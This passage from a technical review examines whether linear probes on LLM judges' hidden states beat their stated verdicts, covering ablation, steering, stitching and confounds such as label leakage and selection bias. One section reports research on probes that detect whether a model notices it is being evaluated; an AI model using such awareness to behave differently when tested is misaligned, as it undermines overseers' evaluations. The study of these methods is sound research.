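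Across the 39 judges, the depth at which a verdict can be changed is almost uncorrelated with how much a probe improves on that verdict (correlation 0.06). The rough 95% interval is −0.26 to 0.37, and depth was measured coarsely, which would weaken any real correlation, so a modest relationship remains possible. There is little reason to expect a strong one, because depth describes how the judge reaches its verdict, right or wrong, while the probe's gain depends on human labels.

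### Removing position and length bias

Deleting the attention heads that contributed most to position bias reduced it by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Deleting heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. The bias therefore depends partly on a small set of heads.

Finding such heads requires deleting components and measuring the effect. A common shortcut, direct logit attribution, multiplies each component's output by the direction that separates the two answer tokens. Its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with their measured effects. The shortcut misses any effect that passes through later components, and Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82% of the biased effect passes through them. Because its effect can also pass through later components, a direction in a middle layer can strongly affect the verdict even if it is nearly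 perpendicular to the answer direction.

For length bias, the researchers fitted a probe that reads length and deleted its direction from the hidden state. Their measure of the bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way. But the verdicts agreed with human labels no more often than before.

This result is evidence against a simple explanation of the probe-output gap, in which the judge's verdict depends on quality but depends more on length. In the two-coordinate example, such a judge would have a margin like m = q + 3l, and deleting l would leave a verdict based on quality. The result fits a margin of m = l better, because deleting l then leaves nothing to base a verdict on. However, the deletion might also have damaged useful information and hidden an improvement.

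Steering along the bias directions flipped about 67% of verdicts, which again shows influence. Mukherjee and Sitaram say they do not make the third claim, that the judge used the probe's direction.

### A shared evaluator with separate output branches

A model's verdict can also depend on the requested format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma 3 12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The two answers are compatible if "similar" requires at least a 4, so some such inconsistencies may be differences in threshold.

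The researchers propose that a shared "latent evaluator" forms the judgement and separate branches turn it into a rating or a label. They looked for these parts in five models as follows:

1. They paired prompts that should get opposite ratings, such as one with a grammatical sentence and one with an ungrammatical sentence.
2. For every connection between components, they estimated how much the expected score would change if the connection carried the first prompt's values during a run on the second. The estimate is (s₁ − s₂) · g, where s₁ and s₂ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts and g is the gradient of the expected score at the receiver.
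3. They kept the connections with the largest estimates, which form a "circuit".
4. They did the same with a version that asks for a label, such as yes or no. The parts common to both circuits are the latent evaluator, and the rest are the branches.

The tasks were judging grammar, entailment, sentence similarity, review sentiment and answer helpfulness. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected score between the paired prompts. Restoring random connections recovered almost nothing. Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task.

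#### Moving the judgement between formats

If the evaluator's output doesn't depend on the format, it should work when copied from one format to the other. The researchers copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt with a top rating into a label prompt that would normally get a negative answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, this flipped 99 to 100% of the labels on four tasks and 66% on the fifth. But across all models, most labels flipped in only 7 of the 24 combinations with results, and fewer than 10% flipped in 11.

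Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to branches that are incompatible with the copied pattern, for example because entailment has three competing labels. But before the experiment, they had reasoned that a copy without effect would mean the judgment is made in the branches. They also acknowledge that the evaluator's activations may themselves depend on the format in these cases.

The steering results raise the same doubt. The researchers averaged the differences in activation between high-rated and low-rated grammar prompts, then added twice this average while the model rated entailment. They also tried a direction from yes-or-no prompts about similarity on ratings of similarity. These are the average ratings before and after steering:

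| Model | Entailment, steered with the grammar direction | Similarity, steered with the yes-or-no direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.75 → 4.94 | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.87 → 4.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.32 → 4.98 | 3.04 → 3.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.27 → 4.21 | 3.40 → 2.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.36 → 4.94 | 3.71 → 3.70 |

Steering along the grammar direction raises ratings in every model, while in Gemma 3 12B all 20 runs with random directions of the same length lowered them. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the direction represents an abstract judgement and that the branches prevent it from crossing formats. A direction that only pushes the model toward high numbers would also work across subjects and fail across formats. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering reduced the standard deviation of the entailment ratings from 1.53 to 0.05, so nearly every item got a 5.

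A more selective test used one attention head in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers trained a rotation of the head's output so that swapping one coordinate between two prompts would reproduce the other prompt's rating. On two transfers between tasks, changing this coordinate by twice its difference between the prompts moved the average rating by 0.42 and 0.49 points, while random rotations moved it by less than 0.01. This comes closer to showing that the model uses what a probe reads, because the change follows the difference between two real prompts. However, the researchers trained the rotation on the model's own ratings, so the coordinate may not match what a probe for human preferences reads.

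#### Deleting the evaluator

To test whether the evaluator is specific to judging, Feldhus and colleagues set its components to zero and asked the models factual questions. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48%, but deleting an equal number of random components reduced it to 20%. In four of the five models, deleting the evaluator generally did less harm than the random deletions. In Gemma 3 12B, it did more harm, reducing accuracy from 79% to 18%, while the random deletions reduced it to 56%.

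The random components could come from any layer, while the evaluator's lie mostly in the middle and late layers, so some of the difference could reflect depth instead of function. The researchers also report that judging collapses without the evaluator, but their appendix describes a different test, in which they replaced the values on the evaluator's connections with values from the opposite prompt. They had selected those connections for carrying the difference between the prompts, so the ratings were bound to change.

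#### How much the branches lose

The output branches may be fragile, but that doesn't mean they lose much of the judgement. Feldhus and colleagues compared four scores with human labels. Averaging their Spearman correlations over the five models gives:

| Task | Greedy score | Expected score | Supervised probe | Single coordinate from one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
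| Sentiment of reviews | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The expected score beats the supervised probe in 10 of the 15 model-task combinations. On these tasks, the probabilities of the rating tokens therefore preserve most of what either method extracts from the hidden states.

### Writing the probe's answer into the model

An experimenter can build a connection between the model's judgement and its answer instead of looking for one the model already has. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, train two linear probes on the same hidden state: a knowledge probe that predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe that predicts the option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe's outputs match the knowledge probe's.

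With a single output per probe and no constants, the calculation is short. Let w be the prediction probe's weights, p = w · h its output, and a the knowledge probe's output. The smallest change that makes the outputs equal is

h′ = h + (a − p) w / ‖w‖²

because w · h′ = p + (a − p) = a. If the knowledge probe gives 2 and the prediction probe gives −1, the hidden state moves along w until the prediction probe also gives 2. The full method does this for all options together and has two settings for strengthening the change.

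These are the accuracies when Park and colleagues applied the change at six layers:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: before → after | Llama: probe | Qwen2.5 7B: before → after | Qwen: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% → 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% → 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9% → 76.8% | 89.1% | 83.2% → 85.5% | 92.5% |
| BBH (algorithmic problems) | 45.1% → 50.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% → 53.6% | 55.4% |
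| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 32.6% → 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% → 49.2% | 50.3% |

On TruthfulQA, the change closes 86% of the gap between the answer and the probe for Llama, but only 25% for Qwen. On ordinary knowledge tests, such as science questions, there is almost no gap to close.

Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from a misalignment between knowledge and prediction. The experiment shows that the prediction probe's directions influence the answer, but not that the model uses the knowledge probe's directions, because the method calculates the knowledge probe's answer and writes it into the model. If the value a came from a larger model instead, writing it in could improve accuracy in the same way.

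Park and colleagues also found that the two sets of directions are farther apart on benchmarks with larger gaps, with a correlation over eight benchmarks of 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen. But both sets come from probes fitted to labels. Where the model's answers are mostly right, the two probes are fitted to nearly the same labels and should have similar directions, so some correlation would arise whatever caused the errors.

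Part of the gap may again be a threshold error. "Undetermined" is the correct answer to about half the questions on the bias tests. Llama chose it 13 to 27% of the time and the probe 38 to 51%. The probe could learn from its labels how often to choose it. The researchers compared KAPPA with two other ways of adjusting a model while it runs, but neither method estimates a simple correction to the options' logits.

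The learned directions are also fairly specific to each dataset, since using them on another dataset often gave little or no improvement. On questions without options, KAPPA raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% but reduced it on GSM8K from 91.6% to 90.7%. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K is far higher when it writes a free answer than when it chooses an option, and the probe for the multiple-choice version reaches only 50.3%. Apparently, most of what the model needs to solve these problems is not yet linearly readable when it has to choose an option.

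### Exchanging parts between versions of a model

Post-training mostly made the models worse at judging authorship and better at judging negated statements. Laubrock tried to find where in the network these changes occurred by combining the base and post-trained versions of the same model.

One method, model stitching, takes the first layers from one version and the remaining layers from the other. It needs no adapter because both versions started from the same weights. As a check, Laubrock made hybrids that took nearly all their layers from one version, and in 15 of 16 cases their sensitivity (d′) was within 0.05 of that version's.

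The second method patches hidden states from one version of the model into the other at selected positions. When the prompt contains a text followed by a question and an answer cue, the experimenter can patch either the text's states or the later ones. If patching the text's states transfers the change, post-training altered how the model represents the text. If the change transfers only with the later states, post-training altered how the model uses the text to answer.

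For authorship, stitching showed that the loss of sensitivity came from the early layers of OLMo 2 and Apertus. From the middle of the network onward, only the states after the text transferred the change. Before the middle, the text's own states also contributed in one of the two models. The improvement on negated statements came from weights in the middle layers. By mid-depth, it too appeared in the states after the statement. Before that point, the statement's own states contributed in all four models tested, strongly in one.

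Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how the models turn what they represent into an answer. The patches in the deeper layers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the text's states would lose influence with depth for almost any judgement. Later positions collect information from the text layer by layer, and changing the text's states after the last layer can't affect the answer. The patches in earlier layers are more informative, and the models differ there. The stitching results show that the change is more than a new output style added in the last layers.

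#### Adding 2,000 labelled judgements

Laubrock also intervened on the training data. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations under five conditions. Three of them added about 2,000 judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a German news text. The labels were correct in the first, random in the second, and followed a stereotype that formal texts come from AI in the third. The fourth condition added an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same texts, and the fifth added no judgements.

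Adding examples with correct labels improved the model's answers on the newspaper and textbook collections but reversed their order on the chat messages. The added examples had little effect on how readily a probe could detect authorship from the text's own hidden states.

Fine-tuning seems to have connected the model's answer to features that the base model already represented, which would explain the reversal on chats. A probe trained on news also ranks chats backwards, and after fine-tuning, the model's answers on the chats followed such a probe, which Laubrock had fitted to the base model. This is the best evidence among these experiments that an answer can come to depend on what a probe reads, but it is only a correlation. The probe and the answers could both follow the same word choices without sharing a direction in the hidden states.

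### Testing for use

A model may be unable to put some decodable information into words. Laubrock cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who identified a small subspace of representations that a model can verbalize. Post-training shapes the content of this subspace. If this applies to quality judgements, a probe could read a judgement outside the subspace that the model cannot state. It would then be useful to know whether the probe's direction lies inside the subspace.

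A direct test of whether the judge uses the probe's information would swap only the component of the hidden state along the probe's direction between two ordinary items. The probe would need to predict human preferences with surface features removed, since otherwise the swap could also change the information about length, as in the two-coordinate example. If the judge uses the probe's information, its verdict should move towards the answer the swapped component supports, and by more than when the same swap is made along random directions. Deleting the component should also make the judge's verdicts less accurate.

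None of these experiments does this with human preferences. They show that middle layers help determine a verdict, that particular heads and directions carry bias, and that training can change which features an answer reflects. They don't show whether the quality signal behind a probe's success affects the judge's verdict at all. Where the probe agrees with people much more often than the judge does, the judge can't be relying fully on that signal, because it would then agree with people about as often as the probe.

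## Confounds that create or inflate a gap, and how to control for them

Researchers need to know that the gap between a probe and a judge's verdict is real before they ask whether the judge uses the information the probe detects. A probe can beat the verdict because it was trained on labels the judge never had, or because the researchers tried hundreds of probes and reported the best one. The text itself can also reveal the label. Most controls for these problems take little compute compared with running the judge.

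### Labels that only the probe received

A probe for human preferences is trained on human preference labels, while the judge works only from its prompt. Suppose the annotators on one benchmark disliked long introductions. The probe can learn this from its training labels, but a prompt that asks for "the better answer" doesn't mention it. Part of the gap between the probe and the judge then comes from what the probe learned from the labels.

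To remove this advantage, Mukherjee and Sitaram gave every method in their comparison of six judges and four benchmarks the same 256 human labels. These are the averages:

| Method | Runs of the judge per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 1 | 0.568 |
| Majority of five sampled verdicts | 5 | 0.581 |
| Order-averaged verdict | 2 | 0.600 |
| Prompt that warns against length and position | 1 | 0.617 |
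| Layer-readout probe | 2 | 0.682 |

The comparison isn't fully equal, because sampling, averaging and rewording, unlike the probe, don't fit anything to the labels. The probe's 6.5-point lead over the reworded prompt therefore combines the advantages of access to the hidden states and training on the target.

Another result from the same study comes closer to separating them. It includes a reader labelled "final-only", presumably the same probe restricted to the last layer. On adversarial LLMBar, this reader reached 0.582, compared with 0.454 for the order-averaged verdict and 0.738 for the probe on all layers. If it is the same probe, fitting the labels to the final layer alone accounts for 13 points of the 28-point gap between the all-layer probe and the verdict. On RewardBench 2, it accounts for only 3 of 15.

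#### Fine-tuning on the same labels

Fine-tuning gives the judge itself the labels. With 256 labels per benchmark, four judges had these average accuracies:

| Method | Mean | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 0.550 | 0.437 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| Probe | 0.634 | 0.774 | 0.537 | 0.592 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.724 | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.753 |

The probe achieves about half of LoRA's average gain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe did worse than the raw verdict, while the judge fine-tuned on the same labels did better, so small changes to the weights brought out something that a linear probe on the logit-lens values missed.

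Full fine-tuning did worse. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 labels and tested it on 590 other items. The fine-tuned model scored 0.659, compared with 0.700 for the original model and 0.753 for a probe on the original. Most of the drop came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 0.716 to 0.569. On the remaining items, the fine-tuned model scored 0.715, above the original's 0.690 but below the probe's 0.781.

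The training mainly taught the model to reply in the expected format, and the researchers used a standard recipe without tuning its settings. They don't claim that probing beats well-tuned fine-tuning, and the LoRA results suggest it often wouldn't.

#### Knowing and learning

A probe trained on labels may recover a judgement the model had already made or learn a new one from the labels. The number of labels needed roughly indicates which. Choosing a threshold from 100 candidate values takes fewer than 7 bits, and choosing whether to reverse a verdict takes one. But a set of 256 yes-or-no labels carries up to 256 bits, enough for a probe to learn a good deal about the annotators' preferences.

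A gap that appears with ten labels is better evidence of an existing judgement than one that needs thousands, and a gap found by a label-free probe is better still. But a probe can learn a simple cue even from a small set of labels. On adversarial LLMBar, the rule "prefer the shorter answer" is right about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the probe trained on 256 labels.

A fair comparison would fit a small model to the same labels as the probe, using only the judge's output, such as its margins in both orders. If the probe still does better, its advantage must come from the hidden states or from its greater flexibility.

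### Quality that shows on the surface

Villuri and colleagues first ran the usual experiment, in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments and labelled each conclusion by its overlap with expected keywords. Probes on the hidden states predicted these labels on new data with an AUC of 0.856. A classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, reached 0.870.

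The researchers then replaced the keyword labels with the judgements of two large language models, which agreed on 99 to 100% of the answers. The share of strictly correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers that had counted as correct were wrong by the new standard. With the better labels, the surface features had a clear lead for the 4B model:

| Standard for a correct answer | AUC: surface features | AUC: probe |
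|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Lenient | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the two sources added nothing. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, and counting words and clauses is enough to detect that.

Labeling answers by keywords also confounds the label with length, because longer answers contain more keywords. Anything that encodes length will therefore predict the label. Testing on new data doesn't expose this, because those labels come from the same rule. Villuri and colleagues conclude that hidden states may well contain information about the correctness of written answers, but that this kind of experiment can't show it.

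#### Difficulty and dates

The question alone can also predict the label. In the same audit, four measures of task difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt length, predicted it better than any probe of the hidden states from before the model began its answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied a related problem with dates. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47% of questions about facts from before its training cutoff and 19% of questions about later ones, so a probe could predict correctness by recognising that a question mentions a recent year. Kazei compared the probe with the best of four classifiers that used features such as the question's words, length, year and rough difficulty category instead of the hidden states.

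On all 784 questions, the probe's accuracy was 2.4 points higher than the best of these classifiers. It was 3.0 points higher on questions from before the cutoff and 2.5 points lower on obscure ones. Results varied by 3 to 6 points between parts of the data, so none of these differences is convincing. But the control doesn't eliminate every result. On PopQA, a collection of factual questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the text classifiers by 24.9 points, and one on Qwen3-1.7B beat them by 4.4 points.

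#### Removing the cues

Mukherjee and Sitaram found that removing length alone from the hidden states gave nearly the same result as removing all nine surface features, with accuracy differing by at most 0.005 on the four benchmarks they checked. Either length was the main cue, or their list lacked the other cues that matter.

Removing a cue can also discard real differences in quality, so a cleaner solution is to make the good and bad items nearly identical, as in the logic task.

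### Labels made by another model

Many studies use a stronger language model to label the answers. A probe trained on those labels learns to predict that model's ratings, including its errors. For example, suppose a labelling model is right about 80% of answers, and its errors depend on writing style, which a probe can detect. A probe that copies it perfectly agrees with 100% of the labels but is right about only 80% of the answers. A judge that is right about 90%, with unrelated errors, agrees with the labels this often:

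0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

The experiment would report a gap of 26 points in the probe's favour, although the judge is more accurate by 10 points.

Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3's ratings as labels, so their results could include an effect of this kind. They justify the choice by citing earlier work that validated powerful models as evaluators, but a labeller can agree well with people on average and still make predictable errors that favour the probe.

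The choice of labeller also affects a probe's measured performance. Srey and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-8B on three kinds of automatic label: word overlap with the reference answer, a factual consistency score, and the judgement of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Gemini labels gave the highest AUC on all three question sets. They probably reflect meaning better than word overlap does, but a high AUC doesn't prove it, because one language model's labels might also be easier to predict from another's hidden states.

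The best control is to check a sample of test items by hand, or by an exact rule, and score both the probe and the judge on that sample. Changing the labeller is an easier check. Kazei used Qwen3-1.7B to label its own answers, then had a larger model with web search relabel all of them. The two sets of labels agreed substantially (κ = 0.78), and the probe still outperformed a classifier based on the question's words under the new labels.

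### How much the probe itself can learn

Even with good labels, a flexible probe may memorise its training data or do the judging itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their field was grammar, where a probe predicts, say, whether a word is a noun or a verb. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. Because a word keeps its random category in the test data, a probe can do well on this "control task" only by memorising words. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

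selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on the real task and 60% on the control task, while a neural network probe scores 93% and 88%. The network is more accurate, but its selectivity, the difference between its two scores, is only 5 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what can easily be read from the hidden states.

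For a judge, the experimenter could assign one random label to all answers to the same question. If some of those answers are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe that recognises questions will pass the control task. Keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split prevents this.

Shuffling the labels item by item, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did, can detect faults in the experiment, such as test items in the training set, but not a probe that is too powerful. Nothing can predict random labels for unseen items, so even a very large probe should score about 50% if the experiment is sound.

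#### Counting the labels a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine sending a set of labels to someone who already has the hidden states. One version of the method works as follows:

1. Send the first block of labels at full cost, which is 1 bit each for balanced yes-or-no labels.
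2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Send the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat until all the labels have been sent, and add up the bits.

A short total means that the probe predicts well and learned to do so from few examples. This invented example compares a probe on hidden states with a threshold fitted to the judge's margin:

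| Labels | Hidden states: bits per label | Margin: bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 201–400 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 401–800 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| **Total bits** | **460** | **485** |

The hidden states have a clear advantage by the last block, but they save only 25 of 800 bits in total because the probe needed several hundred labels before it outperformed the margin. Final accuracy alone would not show this.

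In the review *Probing Classifiers* (2022), Belinkov discusses both methods and warns that a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Villuri and colleagues argue that the most useful comparison for probes of correctness is with everything available outside the model's hidden layers, including the text, the difficulty of the task and the margin.

### Choosing the best of many probes

An experimenter who tries many probes on the same small test set will probably find one that looks good by luck. Li and colleagues, for example, summarised each layer in five ways and used four families of classifier. For a model with 28 layers, that makes 28 × 5 × 4 = 560 combinations, not counting those that combine layers.

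With 100 test items, the accuracy of a useless classifier has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points

The best of many useless classifiers will therefore score well above 50%. Combinations that share a layer or a classifier tend to make the same errors, which reduces the inflation. If all the scores have the same correlation ρ with one another, the expected excess over 50% shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). These are the approximate expected scores of the best classifier:

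| Useless classifiers tried | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 59% | 56% |
| 500 | 65% | 61% | 57% |

Even with strong correlation, 500 attempts can produce a gap of 7 points from nothing.

Kazei's comparison has a small bias of this kind because it sets the best of 29 layers against the best of only four text classifiers. Kazei points out that the difference will be slightly positive on average even if the hidden states add nothing. A test with permuted labels showed that a difference of about one point shouldn't count as evidence.

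Nested selection avoids the problem:

1. Set aside one group of items for testing.
2. Compare all layers, positions and penalties by cross-validation on the remaining items.
3. Refit the winner on all of those remaining items.
4. Score it once on the test group.
5. Repeat with a different test group until every group has had its turn.

Step 4 is still needed when step 2 uses ordinary cross-validation. Cross-validation keeps each probe from being scored on its own training items, but the selected probe's score is the largest of many noisy scores.

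The shuffled-label control should repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer. If the experimenter chooses the layer before shuffling the labels, the control misses the inflation caused by that choice. Random comparisons can also catch other mistakes in an analysis. In a study of reward models, Mukherjee and Sitaram at first found a correlation of about 0.97 between a shortcut for ranking components and the components' real effects. A comparison with random attention heads showed that this was an artefact, and the corrected correlation was 0.32.

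Confidence intervals also need to account for related items. Villuri and colleagues' 1,200 logic items come from only 30 proof structures, and items with the same structure tend to succeed or fail together. The researchers therefore resampled whole structures, because resampling single items would have treated the results as independent and made the intervals too narrow.

### Dependence on the prompt

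A probe's direction can depend heavily on the prompt that produced the hidden states. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this on a probe meant to measure whether a model notices it is being evaluated, rather than one for quality. Researchers build this kind of probe by running the model on prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then subtracting one set's average hidden state from the other's. They score the direction by how well it separates new examples.

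Researchers have used scores from pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other ordinary use, to study whether larger models are more aware of testing. Noël wrote six versions of each prompt and tried all 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. On four Qwen2.5 models, one pair gave a correlation of +0.94 between the score and the logarithm of model size. Changing only the description of ordinary use changed the correlation to −0.82. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for the other 15.

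The directions also differed across prompts. Two directions from the same prompts but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different prompts averaged 0.37.

More test items would not have solved the problem. Noël calculated a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if repeating the measurement under new conditions would rank the models the same way and 0 if the ranking would be arbitrary. For one pair of prompts, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

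Unreported technical choices, such as which layers to include and whether to skip blank tokens when averaging, mattered even more. When Noël included 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores.

Probes for quality may be less sensitive to the prompt. Only the wording of the two prompts defines Noël's directions, while a quality probe also learns from labels on hundreds of items. But the prompt can still affect a quality probe. Srey and colleagues compared probes for correctness when the model answered directly, explained itself in one sentence, or reasoned at length. Probes were generally worst at distinguishing right from wrong answers when the model gave a one-sentence explanation, even though its answers were no less accurate in that condition.

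A study that compares judges by their probes should therefore use several prompt wordings and report how much the results vary. It should do the same for the decoded score, because comparing the probe's best result from five prompts with the decoded score from a single prompt would create a gap through selection.

### Dependence on the dataset

Testing a probe on a new dataset is a good way to find shortcuts, but the results can be hard to interpret. A probe that learned "longer is better" will still do well if longer answers also win in the new dataset. Failure doesn't prove that the probe learned a shortcut, because the new annotators may care about different qualities, or the probe may rank the new items well but put its threshold in the wrong place.

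In the most informative new dataset, the suspected cue predicts the opposite label from the one it predicted in training. If the better answers were longer in training and shorter in testing, a probe that relied on length would score below chance.

Results also differ between models. Kazei trained probes to predict correctness on one of three question sets and tested them on the others. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81% of their advantage over guessing the most common label. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, transfer collapsed. A larger model in the Qwen family did little better on its own data, so size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Kazei suggests that training might explain it, because Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly.

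Training a probe on several datasets at once can help a little. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes transferred badly from one benchmark to another, but a probe trained on pooled datasets gained 3 points on the dataset left out.

### Critiques of truth probes

A deeper objection is that a probe may detect something that merely coincides with truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) retested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. They found that probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on simple negations of them.

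They also argue that better training data would not fully solve the problem. In any finite dataset, truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed, and a probe can succeed by tracking one of those. Similarly, a quality probe may track what the dataset's annotators happened to like.

In Laubrock's experiments, probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones backwards in two base models but correctly after supervised fine-tuning, so the failure depends on the model as well as the method. Adding negated statements to the training set wouldn't answer the conceptual objection, because other features would still coincide with truth in that set.

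#### Label-free probes and random words

Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, examined the label-free method more closely. Its probe assigns the "yes" and "no" versions of a contrast pair the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second requires them to be confident. A probe can satisfy both by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, it can set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss is then zero, although it has learned nothing about truth.

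The researchers showed that this happens in practice by adding one of two irrelevant words to each prompt. Probes often learned to distinguish the words. This is surprising at first, because the same word appears in both versions of a prompt and should disappear when one hidden state is subtracted from the other. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it can survive. A model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for "yes" with "banana" or "no" with "shed", and −1 for the other two combinations:

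| Word in the prompt | "Yes" version | "No" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The average difference over the whole dataset is zero, so centring leaves the differences unchanged. If they vary most along the direction that encodes the word, a label-free probe will find the word instead of the answer.

Laurito and colleagues' remedy is to group similar prompts before centring. They average the two hidden states for each prompt, which removes the difference between "yes" and "no", and sort the averages into clusters. All the "banana" prompts should end up together. Within that cluster, the unwanted difference is always +2, so centring removes it. On film reviews with random words added, the method gave these accuracies for Mistral 7B:

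| Probe | Ordinary centring | Centring by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Burns and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | – |

They could not reproduce another failure that Farquhar and colleagues had reported on a dataset about encyclopedia entries, where three models did well even with ordinary centring. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish what a model knows from what it attributes to a character or author it is imitating.

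The critique also applies to Maiya and colleagues' label-free preference probes, which could pick up whether the stated verdict names the longer answer. Clustering the prompts by which answer is longer might remove that feature, but Laurito and colleagues did not test preferences.

### Comparing items with the same output

A probe may also succeed mainly where the model's output is already right, in which case it has found little beyond the source of that output. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) control for this in models that answer questions about videos. Their benchmark has 1,404 pairs of videos of simulated physical scenes. One video in each pair shows enough to answer the question. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question has no answer, so the model should say it can't tell.

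The models often answered anyway. Qwen3-VL-8B declined to answer only 28% of the unanswerable items. Yet linear probes trained on one type of scene or question could distinguish answerable from unanswerable items of another type. To check that they weren't just detecting the items that the model had declined to answer, the researchers repeated the training and testing with only the unanswerable items that the model had answered, each paired with its answerable twin. Averaging their results over 12 transfers gives these AUCs:

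| Model | All items | Only where the model wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The restriction makes almost no difference for Qwen and LLaVA. For Gemma, three of the transfers drop by 0.21 to 0.31, and all three are tested on questions about details that an unobstructed video doesn't show.

These AUCs are somewhat too high because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best layer for each transfer. In their smallest set, which has 202 pairs, the best of 37 useless layers would have an AUC of about 0.56 if the layers were independent. This selection effect can't explain an average near 0.8, but it means the weakest transfers, at 0.48 to 0.58, provide no evidence of a signal.

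The probes may also detect a visible wall or an unfinished movement without representing that the question is unanswerable, though transfer between different kinds of scene makes this less likely. The control also holds only the written reply constant. The researchers did not compare the probes with the probability of a reply such as "I don't know", which might have distinguished the items too. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B that it could decline raised its correct refusals from 28% to 39% and its mistaken refusals from 1% to 9%, so the prompt mostly lowered its threshold for refusing.

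#### Adapting the control to pairwise judges

Keeping only the errors would not work for a judge that chooses between two answers, because whenever its verdict is wrong, the correct verdict is the opposite one. A probe trained on those pairs could read the verdict, reverse it and score 100% without any information about quality.

A probe trained on all pairs and tested only on the model's errors has the opposite problem, because its score depends on how independent it is of the model's verdict. A coin flip would correct half of the errors, but it would also reverse half of the correct verdicts. Chance is therefore 50% for the probe on Qwen3-4B, which scored 63% on the model's errors.

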